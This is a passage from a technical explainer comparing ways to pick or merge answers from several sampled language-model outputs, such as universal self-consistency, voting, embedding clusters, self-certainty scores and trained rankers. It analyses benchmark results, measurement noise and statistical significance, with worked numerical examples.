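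A difference in prompts may also explain part of the loss. In the same paper, a single answer written with a different step-by-step prompt scored 29.2, 32.7 and 31.8 for the three models. These scores are 4.6 to 6.6 points above those of the single answers in the table, so changing the prompt usually moved the scores more than consensus did. If the 8 or 16 answers came from a slightly different prompt than the single answer, that alone could have lowered their scores.

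In another of their tests, each model wrote eight candidates and was then prompted to choose the most robust one, selecting for quality rather than consensus. On the finance questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 18.8 with this method, almost the same as with consensus. Two selection methods with such different aims would be unlikely to fail by the same amount, so this result also suggests that the candidates themselves may have been worse than the single answer.

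### What the scores measure

ROUGE and BLEU measure word overlap with a reference, so a better answer can score lower because it uses different words. In Oh and Lee's test, Llama-3.3-70B scored 25.4 in ROUGE-1 on the news summaries and Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.9. The larger model probably scored lower because its summaries differed from the references in length or style, not because it summarizes news that much worse. If ROUGE can rank two models so implausibly, a half-point difference between two ways of choosing a summary is very weak evidence that one is better.

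The same selections can also score better on one measure and worse on another. On SummScreen, Chen and colleagues found that USC raised ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points over a random pick but lowered BERTScore, which compares meanings, by 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B on MS MARCO, USC raised ROUGE-L by 0.1 points but lowered BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, by 0.6. If a researcher reported only one measure, either result could look like a small gain or a small loss, depending on the measure chosen.

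Judge models avoid the problem of exact wording, but their scores depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. Oh and Lee report that their own method, using Llama-3.1-8B, answered 43.5% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully in the main results and 76.7% in an additional experiment, presumably because the two used different scoring rules. Gains are comparable only under the same rule, and absolute scores from different papers can't be compared.

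If a judge makes random errors, a measured gain is usually smaller than the true one. Suppose the judge gives the wrong rating with probability e, regardless of whether the answer is true. When the true share of truthful answers is t, the measured share is

$$t(1-e) + (1-t)e = e + (1-2e)\,t$$

so a difference between two methods shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 5% to 10%, PaLM 2-L's gain of 4.8 points on TruthfulQA would correspond to a true gain of 5.3 to 6.0. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the judge tends to accept conventional-sounding answers and the selector tends to choose them, the measured gain could be larger than the true one, or even entirely false.

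Kankariya and Arık's results allow a rough check on this kind of noise. They compared the answers of four differently prompted agents to each question from Humanity's Last Exam. Where all four agents gave the same answer, any choice among them should score the same, but one agent scored 51.7%, the final selection 52.4% and the oracle 52.6%. Errors in grouping or grading the answers therefore created differences of up to 0.9 percentage points.

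### Whether the differences could be chance

Two methods that answer the same questions differ only on the questions where one is right and the other wrong. Let R and D again be the numbers of answers that selection corrects and spoils. If selection really made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, and R − D would have a standard deviation of about √(R + D). The ratio

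$$z = \frac{R-D}{\sqrt{R+D}}$$

shows how unusual the result is, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance.

Llama-3.3-70B solved about four fewer HumanEval problems with selection. If selection corrected four answers and spoiled eight, z would be −1.2, which could easily be chance. PaLM 2-L gained about 39 of 817 questions on TruthfulQA. Even if a quarter of the ratings changed, z would be 2.7, so that gain is probably real. gpt-3.5-turbo gained only about 16 questions, and if 100 ratings changed, z would be 1.6. Papers could settle such cases by reporting R and D, but they usually give only the two overall scores.

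Ontalvilla and colleagues' repeated draws show that a single run can mislead. With eight candidates from Qwen3 8B, the standard deviation between draws was 1.8 points for USC and 2.1 for a single sample, both much larger than USC's average gain of 0.7. If the two varied independently, a researcher who ran each method once would find USC behind about 40% of the time. With 16 candidates from the study's Llama model, where the average gain was 3.7 points, this would still happen about 12% of the time.

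Averaging over several benchmarks makes small gains easier to detect. If the ± values in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* are standard deviations over the three runs, GPT-4o's average gain of 1.0 points is about three times its standard error, and Llama-3.1-8B's average gain of 5.0 points is about seven times. With only three runs, GPT-4o's gain is still borderline. Llama's gain of 3.2 points on the team-allocation puzzles is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so that result is weak evidence by itself.

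Chen and colleagues got standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points by reordering the same answers, so these figures leave out the variation from drawing new samples. The gains of 7 to 12 points on mathematics are far too large for that variation to matter, but the smaller gains on summaries are harder to judge without repeated sampling.

### When the gain should be large

Selection can change the score only on questions where the candidates differ in quality. Suppose the model might give one of two answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and a program picks the majority answer among nine candidates.

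| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that the majority is right | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | −13 points |
| 60% | 73% | +13 points |
| 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| 80% | 98% | +18 points |
| 95% | nearly 100% | +5 points |

A selector that chose the majority answer on half of the questions and a random answer on the rest would get half of each change, including half of the loss in the first row.

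You can't tell from average accuracy which row applies. A model that scores 70% might have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case a vote over nine samples would raise its score to 90%. Or it might always get the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong. Its candidates would then always agree, and selection would gain nothing.

A correct answer can be the most common one without appearing in more than half of the samples. If the model gives it 40% of the time and gives each of three different wrong answers 20% of the time, the correct answer will usually be the most common in a large enough set of samples. Consensus works best when the mistakes are scattered like this.

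Kankariya and Arık provide some evidence on how disagreement affects the gain. They sorted the exam questions by how many different answers the four agents gave, then compared one agent's answer with the answer finally chosen from the four. The figures are for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Different answers | Questions | One agent | Final choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
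| 2 | 718 | 26.6% | 35.9% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 321 | 11.2% | 23.4% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 208 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 20.7% |

More than 90% of the gain came from questions with two or three different answers, although these made up only 42% of the total. When all four answers differed, the final choice was right about as often as a random pick, which would be right 5.2% of the time (20.7% ÷ 4, with one correct answer in four). USC's figures would differ because here the candidates came from different prompts and the model was selecting the best answer. But a consensus method would have even less information to use in the last row, where no two answers agree.

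This selector could go against the majority, so it sometimes chose a right answer that most of the agents had missed. When the right answer was outnumbered, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 58 of 140 cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 46 of 209. The paper describes the result as a net accuracy gain of 2.1 to 2.4 points across four models, but those figures are the number of recovered answers divided by the number of questions. They leave out cases where the selector rejected a correct majority, so the true net gain could be smaller.

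The selector also has to be capable enough to pick the better answer when candidates disagree. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, USC with a 1-billion-parameter selector did about as well as picking at random. Among the Gemini models, choosing the most robust of eight candidates on Humanity's Last Exam beat a single step-by-step answer by 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The candidates and the single answer came from different prompts, so selection may not account for the whole gain. The strongest model gained the most, the opposite of the pattern in the older tests, where the benchmarks were easy for stronger models and left them little to correct. On the exam, even Gemini 3.1 Pro got more than half of the questions wrong with a single answer, which left many errors for a capable selector to correct.

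## Other ways to use the same candidates

A program can also produce one answer without a selection prompt by scoring the candidates with a formula, having a model compare them two at a time, or having a model write a new answer from all of them. Several studies have run such methods on the same pools as USC, so the differences in the results come from the methods.

### Counting shared words

The cheapest score counts words. The program lists the distinct words in each candidate, measures how much each pair of lists overlaps, and returns the candidate with the highest total. This is the same sum as in the coffee example, with words in place of countries. Take three answers about a bridge:

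- A: The bridge closed after an inspection found cracks.
- B: Inspectors found cracks, so the bridge closed.
- C: The bridge stayed open after an inspection found no cracks.

A and B agree, and C contradicts them. But A shares more words with C (7 of 11 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.64) than with B (5 of 10, or 0.50). B and C share 4 of 13 (0.31). Adding each answer's similarities to the other two gives 1.14 for A, 0.94 for C and 0.81 for B. The program returns A, one of the two answers that agree, but it ranks C above B.

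Jain and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in 2024. Oh and Lee tested a version that also weights words by how often they occur and by the probability the model assigned to them. The table compares its averages with those of the vote, USC, and Oh and Lee's own method, Latent Self-Consistency. Each method chose from ten candidates per question.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: short | Free-form | Qwen3-8B: short | Free-form | Llama-3.3-70B: short | Free-form |
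|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 72.2 | – | 77.1 | – | 82.7 | – |
| Word overlap | 70.0 | 63.8 | 74.9 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| USC | 67.7 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 72.3 | 65.2 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 77.6 |

On short answers, word overlap scored 2.3 points higher than USC with the smallest Llama model, but 0.5 and 1.4 points lower with the other two. Word overlap added at most 0.03% to the running time.

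The free-form averages match a plain mean of seven scores, four of which are tests of Python code. Two others measure similarity in meaning to a reference text and differ by less than half a point between methods, so the averages mostly reflect how well each method chooses programs. On the code tests, repeated runs of one method typically varied by one to three points, so most of the differences between the averages are too small to rank the methods.

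No method in the table clearly beats the vote where it applies, so a developer might count votes on short-answer questions and use another method for the rest. Sorting the questions in advance can be difficult, though. When Oh and Lee gave GPT-4o-mini 50 short questions that call for an explanation, such as "What is recursion in computer science?", it labelled only seven as open-ended. It is probably safer to sample the candidates first and count votes only if a parser can extract an answer from every one.

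### Trained summary tokens

Latent Self-Consistency, described earlier, adds six special tokens after each candidate and compares the resulting vectors. The tokens have no useful meaning at first, so their embeddings have to be trained.

For each training question, Oh and Lee collected about ten responses and labelled each one with its final answer. Training pulls together the vectors of responses that share a label and pushes the others apart. If $z_i$ is the vector of response $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P_i$ is the set of other responses with the same label, the quantity that training minimises is

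$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/0.07)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/0.07)}$$

where N is the number of responses. The fraction is close to 1 when response $i$ is much more similar to response $j$ than to the rest. The label is simply the answer the model gave, right or wrong, so nobody has to supply correct answers. This also means that the tokens learn to detect agreement and learn nothing about truth.

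Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the six token vectors, which total 24,576 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. The training sets were also small, with 2,670 examples for the Llama models and 1,520 for Qwen. To prepare the tokens for free-form text, Oh and Lee took written explanations of MMLU questions and deleted the closing sentence that named the option, so the tokens had to represent the conclusion using the explanation alone.

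One check suggests that the tokens do capture conclusions. A GSM8K problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Oh and Lee looked at the model's next-word prediction at each of the six positions after a correct solution. At the fourth and fifth, the model predicted "72", the right total, with a probability of almost 100%.

On short answers, the method beat USC by 4.6 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4 with Qwen3-8B and 0.1 with Llama-3.3-70B. Four of the six benchmarks come from the datasets that supplied the training questions, which could inflate its scores. On the other two, it led by 2.5 and 4.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by less than a point on each with Qwen3-8B. With Llama-3.3-70B, it beat USC on one and lost on the other.

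Oh and Lee also tried comparing each candidate only with its nearest neighbours. For each number of neighbours K, the program finds the highest average similarity that any candidate has to its K nearest neighbours. It then uses the K just before the largest drop in that average. If three of five candidates have similarities of 0.9 to each other and all other similarities are 0.1, the highest average is 0.9 for two neighbours and 0.63 for three, so the program uses two. This method raised Llama-3.1-8B's short-answer average to 72.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's to 76.5. With 20 candidates on TruthfulQA, it chose from the majority set less often (87.6% of the time, compared with 93.5%), perhaps because open-ended answers don't form sharply separated groups.

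The method's scores are more reliable on some tasks than others. With Llama-3.1-8B, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points on TriviaQA, 14 on MATH, 17 on HumanEval and 22 on TruthfulQA. The vote share was off by 4 points on TriviaQA and 8 on MATH. The word-overlap score was off by 32 to 68 points across the same four benchmarks, so it can rank candidates but shouldn't serve as a probability.

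### Clusters of similar answers

Ontalvilla and colleagues get their vectors from an existing embedding model, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so they need no training of their own. Their program has four steps:

1. Convert each candidate to a vector.
2. Merge the closest candidates, then the closest groups, until all are in one group.
3. Choose the number of groups at which candidates are closest to their own group compared with the nearest other one (the silhouette score).
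4. Take the largest group and return the candidate nearest its centre.

The largest group is treated as the majority set. The silhouette score is defined only for two or more groups, so the program will split a pool even when every candidate agrees, unless it handles that case separately.

The study ran this method, USC, and self-certainty (explained below) on candidates from the same pools. The results here are for eight candidates, measured by accuracy in the first four rows and by ROUGE-1 for the news summaries.

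| Task | Model | Random pick | USC | Clusters | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | **70.0** | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3 8B | 83.5 | 84.2 | **86.2** | 84.8 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 59.7 | **60.0** | 54.9 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | **88.3** | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| News summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.4 | **29.6** | **29.6** |
| News summaries | Qwen3 8B | 27.8 | 27.5 | **27.9** | 27.8 |

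With eight candidates, USC and clustering were each more accurate in two of the four comparisons, by at most two points. Clustering did better mainly with larger pools, where USC's accuracy falls or the prompt no longer fits in the context window.

On news summaries, USC scored below a random pick with both models. For Llama the deficit was 0.8 points, which is very unlikely to be chance because repeated draws varied by only about 0.1. The deficit also grew from 0.4 points with four candidates to 1.0 with 16. The model must therefore have tended to choose summaries that share fewer words with the reference, though these may still have been good.

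With four candidates from Qwen3 8B on MATH500, USC beat even the counted vote, 88.3% to 86.4%. Votes among few candidates often tie, and a selector with some ability to judge mathematics will break ties better than a fixed rule. With eight candidates, the vote led by half a percentage point.

Clustering whole solutions loses some accuracy because the vectors also reflect how each solution is written. With 16 candidates from Llama on MATH500, clustering the full text gave 61.9%, clustering only the extracted final answers gave 66.4%, and counting votes gave 67.3%. This suggests that clustering on free-form tasks could be improved by having the model end each candidate with a one-sentence conclusion and embedding only that sentence.

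Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that the grouping step adds little, because returning the candidate nearest the centre of the whole pool worked nearly as well. Their figures support this for Llama but not for Qwen3 8B. With eight candidates, Qwen3 8B scored 87.8% using grouping and 86.2% using the overall centre, and with 256 candidates the gap was 4.5 points. When a pool contains two distinct answers, its centre lies between them, and the nearest candidate may be a poor example of either.

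### How sure the model was of its words

Self-certainty ignores agreement. Kang and colleagues score each response separately, by how far the model's token probabilities were from uniform while it was writing. For a response of L tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. The program returns the response with the highest score.

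Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, the score for that step is 0. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is 2.08. But if two have 0.4999 each and the other two 0.0001 each, the score is 3.57, even though the two likeliest tokens are equally probable. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so the score depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nearly all of them are irrelevant at any given step.

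Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty because it worked best in their tests. More familiar measures, such as the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, rose with the length of the response and often favored responses that repeated themselves and never reached an answer. In one of their examples, a mistake in the first step of a solution lowered self-certainty for the correct steps that followed.

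The comparison between self-certainty and USC used Llama-3.1-8B. With eight candidates, both methods scored 87.3% on GSM8K and differed by at most 0.2 points on MATH and LiveBench-Math, while self-certainty led by 1.6 points on CRUXEval. With 64 candidates, self-certainty led by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 4.6 on CRUXEval, because its accuracy rose with the larger pool and USC's fell. Self-certainty also beat USC on LiveCodeBench with programs generated by Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B.

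Larger pools don't always help. On MATH500 with Llama, Ontalvilla and colleagues found that self-certainty peaked at 55.0% with 16 candidates and fell to 51.7% with 256, below a random pick. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline with stable rank, another score computed for each response on its own. They point out that this kind of score can't cancel errors as a vote does, and that a larger pool is more likely to contain an outlier with an unusually high score.

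Where answers can be counted, self-certainty works better as a weight on votes than as a replacement for them. Kang and colleagues rank the N responses by certainty and give the response at rank r

$$(N-r+1)^p$$

votes for its answer. Suppose the five responses to a question, from most to least certain, answer 30, 30, 32, 32 and 32. A plain vote (p = 0) returns 32. With p = 1, the responses have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 30 wins by nine to six. With p = 0.3, the answer 32 wins again, by about 3.6 to 3.1. On MATH with 64 responses, the weighting raised the vote's accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1% at the best value of p tested.

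Choosing the answer whose responses have the highest average certainty works very badly. On MATH, it scored 46.9% with eight responses and 32.9% with 64, while taking the first usable response scored 49.1%. An answer that occurs only once can win with one high score, and larger pools contain more such answers. Certainty is useful here only when combined with the number of responses that agree.

### Which scores need more than text

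USC needs only text, but some of the scores above need more.

| Method | What the program must have | Extra work for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| USC | Text | One call that reads all eight |
| Word overlap, unweighted | Text | Almost none |
| Word overlap, weighted | Text and the probability of each written token | Almost none |
| Latent Self-Consistency | The model's internal representations, and training | 48 tokens |
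| Clusters | Text and a separate embedding model | Eight short passes through that model |
| Self-certainty | The probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step | Almost none |

Services that return probabilities often give them only for the few most likely tokens at each step. These are enough to compute the weighted word count but not self-certainty, because most of the self-certainty score comes from the unlikely tokens.

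Embedding models need only the candidates' text, but running one takes extra computation. The one in Ontalvilla and colleagues' main experiments has 8 billion parameters, as many as the models that generated the candidates. They also tried using the generating model's own internal representation of the last token, which avoids a second model but requires access to that model's internals. On MATH500 with eight candidates, using this representation instead of the embedding model lowered the score by about 1.3 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen3 8B.

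A small embedding model may be enough. Oh and Lee replaced their summary tokens with vectors from SBERT, a family of sentence-embedding models. They used SBERT both as released and after training it on agreement in the same way. The candidates came from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | MATH | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC | 44.8 | 70.1 | 44.2 | 56.9 |
| SBERT as released | 43.9 | 71.8 | 42.7 | 56.7 |
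| SBERT trained on agreement | 50.4 | 74.4 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 52.6 | 74.1 | 43.5 | 57.9 |

SBERT as released did about as well as USC and needed no selection call. Training it on agreement raised its MATH score by 6.5 points. A developer who has access only to a model's text output can therefore get most of the benefit of Latent Self-Consistency on short answers. On the two free-form tasks, the four methods scored within 1.5 points of each other. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and a more capable selector might easily beat SBERT.

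### Comparing candidates in pairs

A model may find two candidates easier to compare than eight. In a pairwise contest, the program shows the model every pair, asks which answer is better, and returns the candidate with the most wins. With n candidates this takes n(n−1)/2 calls, which is 28 for eight candidates and 120 for 16. Each candidate appears in n − 1 calls, so the model reads seven times as much candidate text as in a single USC prompt when there are eight candidates, and 15 times as much when there are 16. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, doubles both the number of calls and the amount of text.

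Pairwise comparisons are better suited to choosing the highest-quality answer than the most consistent one, because consistency depends on the whole pool of candidates. A model that sees only two answers can judge which is better or whether they agree, but if they disagree, it can't tell which one matches most of the other candidates.

Jeong and colleagues compared MAP-SQL, their method for choosing among SQL queries, with other selection methods, but not with USC. MAP-SQL puts up to eight candidates in one prompt. The results below are for queries from Agentar-Scale-SQL-Generation-32B on the BIRD benchmark, and the call counts are averages over questions. The listwise row is for a single ranking, without MAP-SQL's repeated orders.

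| Method | Calls, 8 candidates | Accuracy | Calls, 32 candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common result | 0 | 71.38% | 0 | 70.93% |
| Scoring each query alone | 8 | 71.45% | 32 | 71.71% |
| Pairwise contests | 6.11 | 71.25% | 129.93 | 71.06% |
| One listwise ranking | 0.71 | 72.23% | 4.72 | 72.75% |

Comparing every pair would take 28 calls for eight candidates and 496 for 32. The pairwise call counts are lower because the program ran the queries first and compared only those with different results. If five of eight queries return one result and three return another, 15 pairs remain. Prose answers can't be run, so eight of them would need all 28 comparisons. The listwise method handles 32 candidates by moving a window of eight up the list four places at a time, which takes at most seven calls.

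The pairwise contests took extra calls but hardly differed in accuracy from choosing the most common result. With queries from a smaller generator, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, they did worse, scoring 69.30% with eight candidates and 68.12% with 32, while the most common result scored 70.08% and 69.95%. On EHRSQL, a set of questions about health records, pairwise selection from 32 candidates beat the most common result by about four points but used 1.34 million input tokens per question. A single listwise ranking scored half a point higher than pairwise selection and used 48,060 input tokens.

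The listwise selector had some advantages over the pairwise one. Its prompt included notes that a model had written from training questions with known answers, for example that a question about the latest event calls for sorting by date. Its list also began with the most common results, which helps a selector that favors early positions. Without the notes or repeated orderings, it scored 71.64% and 71.32% with eight candidates from the two generators, still 0.4 and 2.0 points above the pairwise selector. Part of that lead may come from the sorted list.

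### Learning to rank the pool

If a developer has questions with known answers, a small program can learn which features of a candidate go with being right. Marina and colleagues do this with a method called RISC. It groups the responses by final answer and describes each answer with five numbers:

- the length of the answer in characters;
- its number of votes divided by the leading answer's number;
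- the distance from its vector to the average vector of all the answers, weighted by votes;
- how far the least typical step in its reasoning strays from the rest of that reasoning;
- how many points in its reasoning match points at a similar stage in other responses with the same answer.

A set of decision trees combines these numbers into a score. Training compares pairs of answers to the same question and gives more weight to mistakes that would change the top of the ranking. Apart from the original samples, the method needs only a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, so it makes no extra calls to the language model.

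The second and third features let the ranker pick an answer that did not win the vote. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people and works, the ranker gave answers more credit for being close to the centre when they were not the most common. This can help when several candidates give slightly different versions of the right name and split its vote.

With Llama-3.1-8B, RISC with ten samples matched the accuracy of plain voting with 35 samples on PopQA, 20 on HotpotQA and 14 on MATH500. With only five samples each, RISC was 5% to 6% more accurate than voting in relative terms, so an accuracy of 40% would rise to a little over 42%. Marina and colleagues compared RISC with voting and with confidence-based methods, but not with USC. In other studies, USC with the same model was much less accurate than voting on short answers, so RISC would probably beat USC there.

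Rankers trained on one of the two question-answering sets still worked on the other, but did much worse on MATH500. Answer length was one of the most useful features on the question-answering sets, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. A ranker could therefore score higher by favoring answers that name more than one possibility, although Marina and colleagues expected correct answers to be shorter.

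RISC also needs a short final answer that it can extract and group, so it can't replace USC on summaries or essays. Its third feature would still apply to free-form answers, and a developer could add others, such as length or self-certainty, but someone would have to rate enough of these answers to train the ranker.

### Writing a new answer from the candidates

Every method so far returns one of the original answers, so it fails when all of them are wrong. A model that writes a new answer can still be right. Take a question about the total price of 12 tickets at $15 each, with a 10% discount and then a $6 booking fee. One candidate forgets the fee and gets $162. Another forgets the discount and gets $186. Both are wrong, so even the oracle would score zero on this pool. A model that reads both can combine the discount from the first with the fee from the second and get the correct price,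 $168.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a method of this kind, Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*. They argue that choosing a whole candidate wastes the agreement between parts of different candidates. Their method extracts what segments of the candidates have in common and combines it into a new output. An optional earlier step keeps only a set of highly similar candidates, which should remove outliers, and another merges near-duplicates to shorten the prompt.

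They report significant improvements over the baselines on summarization, code generation and mathematics, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced both. These might merge answers more reliably, but they also make fewer of the scattered mistakes that merging can repair.

How much merging helps depends on which parts of the candidates the model keeps. In the earlier example of three finance answers scored on ten criteria, a merged answer with only the shared points would score 40, no better than the most typical candidate, while one with every point would score 80. But keeping every point also keeps every error, including those that only one candidate made.

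Merging can also introduce errors that selection can't. The model may copy a number wrongly, join two steps that rest on different assumptions, or compromise between conflicting answers. In the ticket problem, a model that averaged $162 and $186 would answer $174, which no candidate supports. A merged answer has to be checked from the start because it can't be traced to a particular sample, as a selected one can. This is fairly easy for code, because a program can run the merged version and the originals on the same inputs and check whether the merged version's results match those of any original.

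A merged answer costs more than a selected one because the model has to write it in full. With eight candidates of 500 tokens and the prices assumed earlier, the total rises from 9.6 to 10.6 times the cost of a single answer. The wait grows proportionally more, because the model has to write another 500 tokens after the samples are finished instead of about ten. This roughly doubles the number of tokens written one after another. Oh and Lee give this delay as a drawback of Fine-Grained Self-Consistency.

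### Voting on each part

When an answer has fixed parts, a program can merge candidates without another model call. If the task is to extract ten fields from an invoice, the program can take the most common value for each field, and the resulting record can be correct even if no candidate has all ten right.

Voting on each field separately can improve accuracy a lot. Suppose a record has ten fields, and each is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A single candidate is then completely right only 11% of the time. With nine candidates, at least one is completely right 64% of the time, so an oracle that always picked the best candidate would score 64%. A majority vote on one field is right 98% of the time, so all ten winning fields are right 82% of the time. In practice, errors are less independent. If a smudged date causes the same error on every attempt, voting on that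 field won't help.

Separate votes can also produce a record that contradicts itself, even when every candidate is consistent. Three candidates describe the same train journey:

| | Departure | Duration | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 9:00 | 2 hours | 11:00 |
| Candidate 2 | 9:00 | 3 hours | 12:00 |
| Candidate 3 | 10:00 | 2 hours | 12:00 |
| Winner of each vote | 9:00 | 2 hours | 12:00 |

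The winning values don't add up, even though each candidate's times do. If the program knows how the fields are related, it can vote on two of them and calculate the third. Voting on departure and duration gives an arrival time of 11:00, voting on arrival and duration gives a departure time of 10:00, and voting on departure and arrival gives a journey of three hours. These results match Candidates 1, 3 and 2 respectively, so the answer depends on which two fields the developer chooses.
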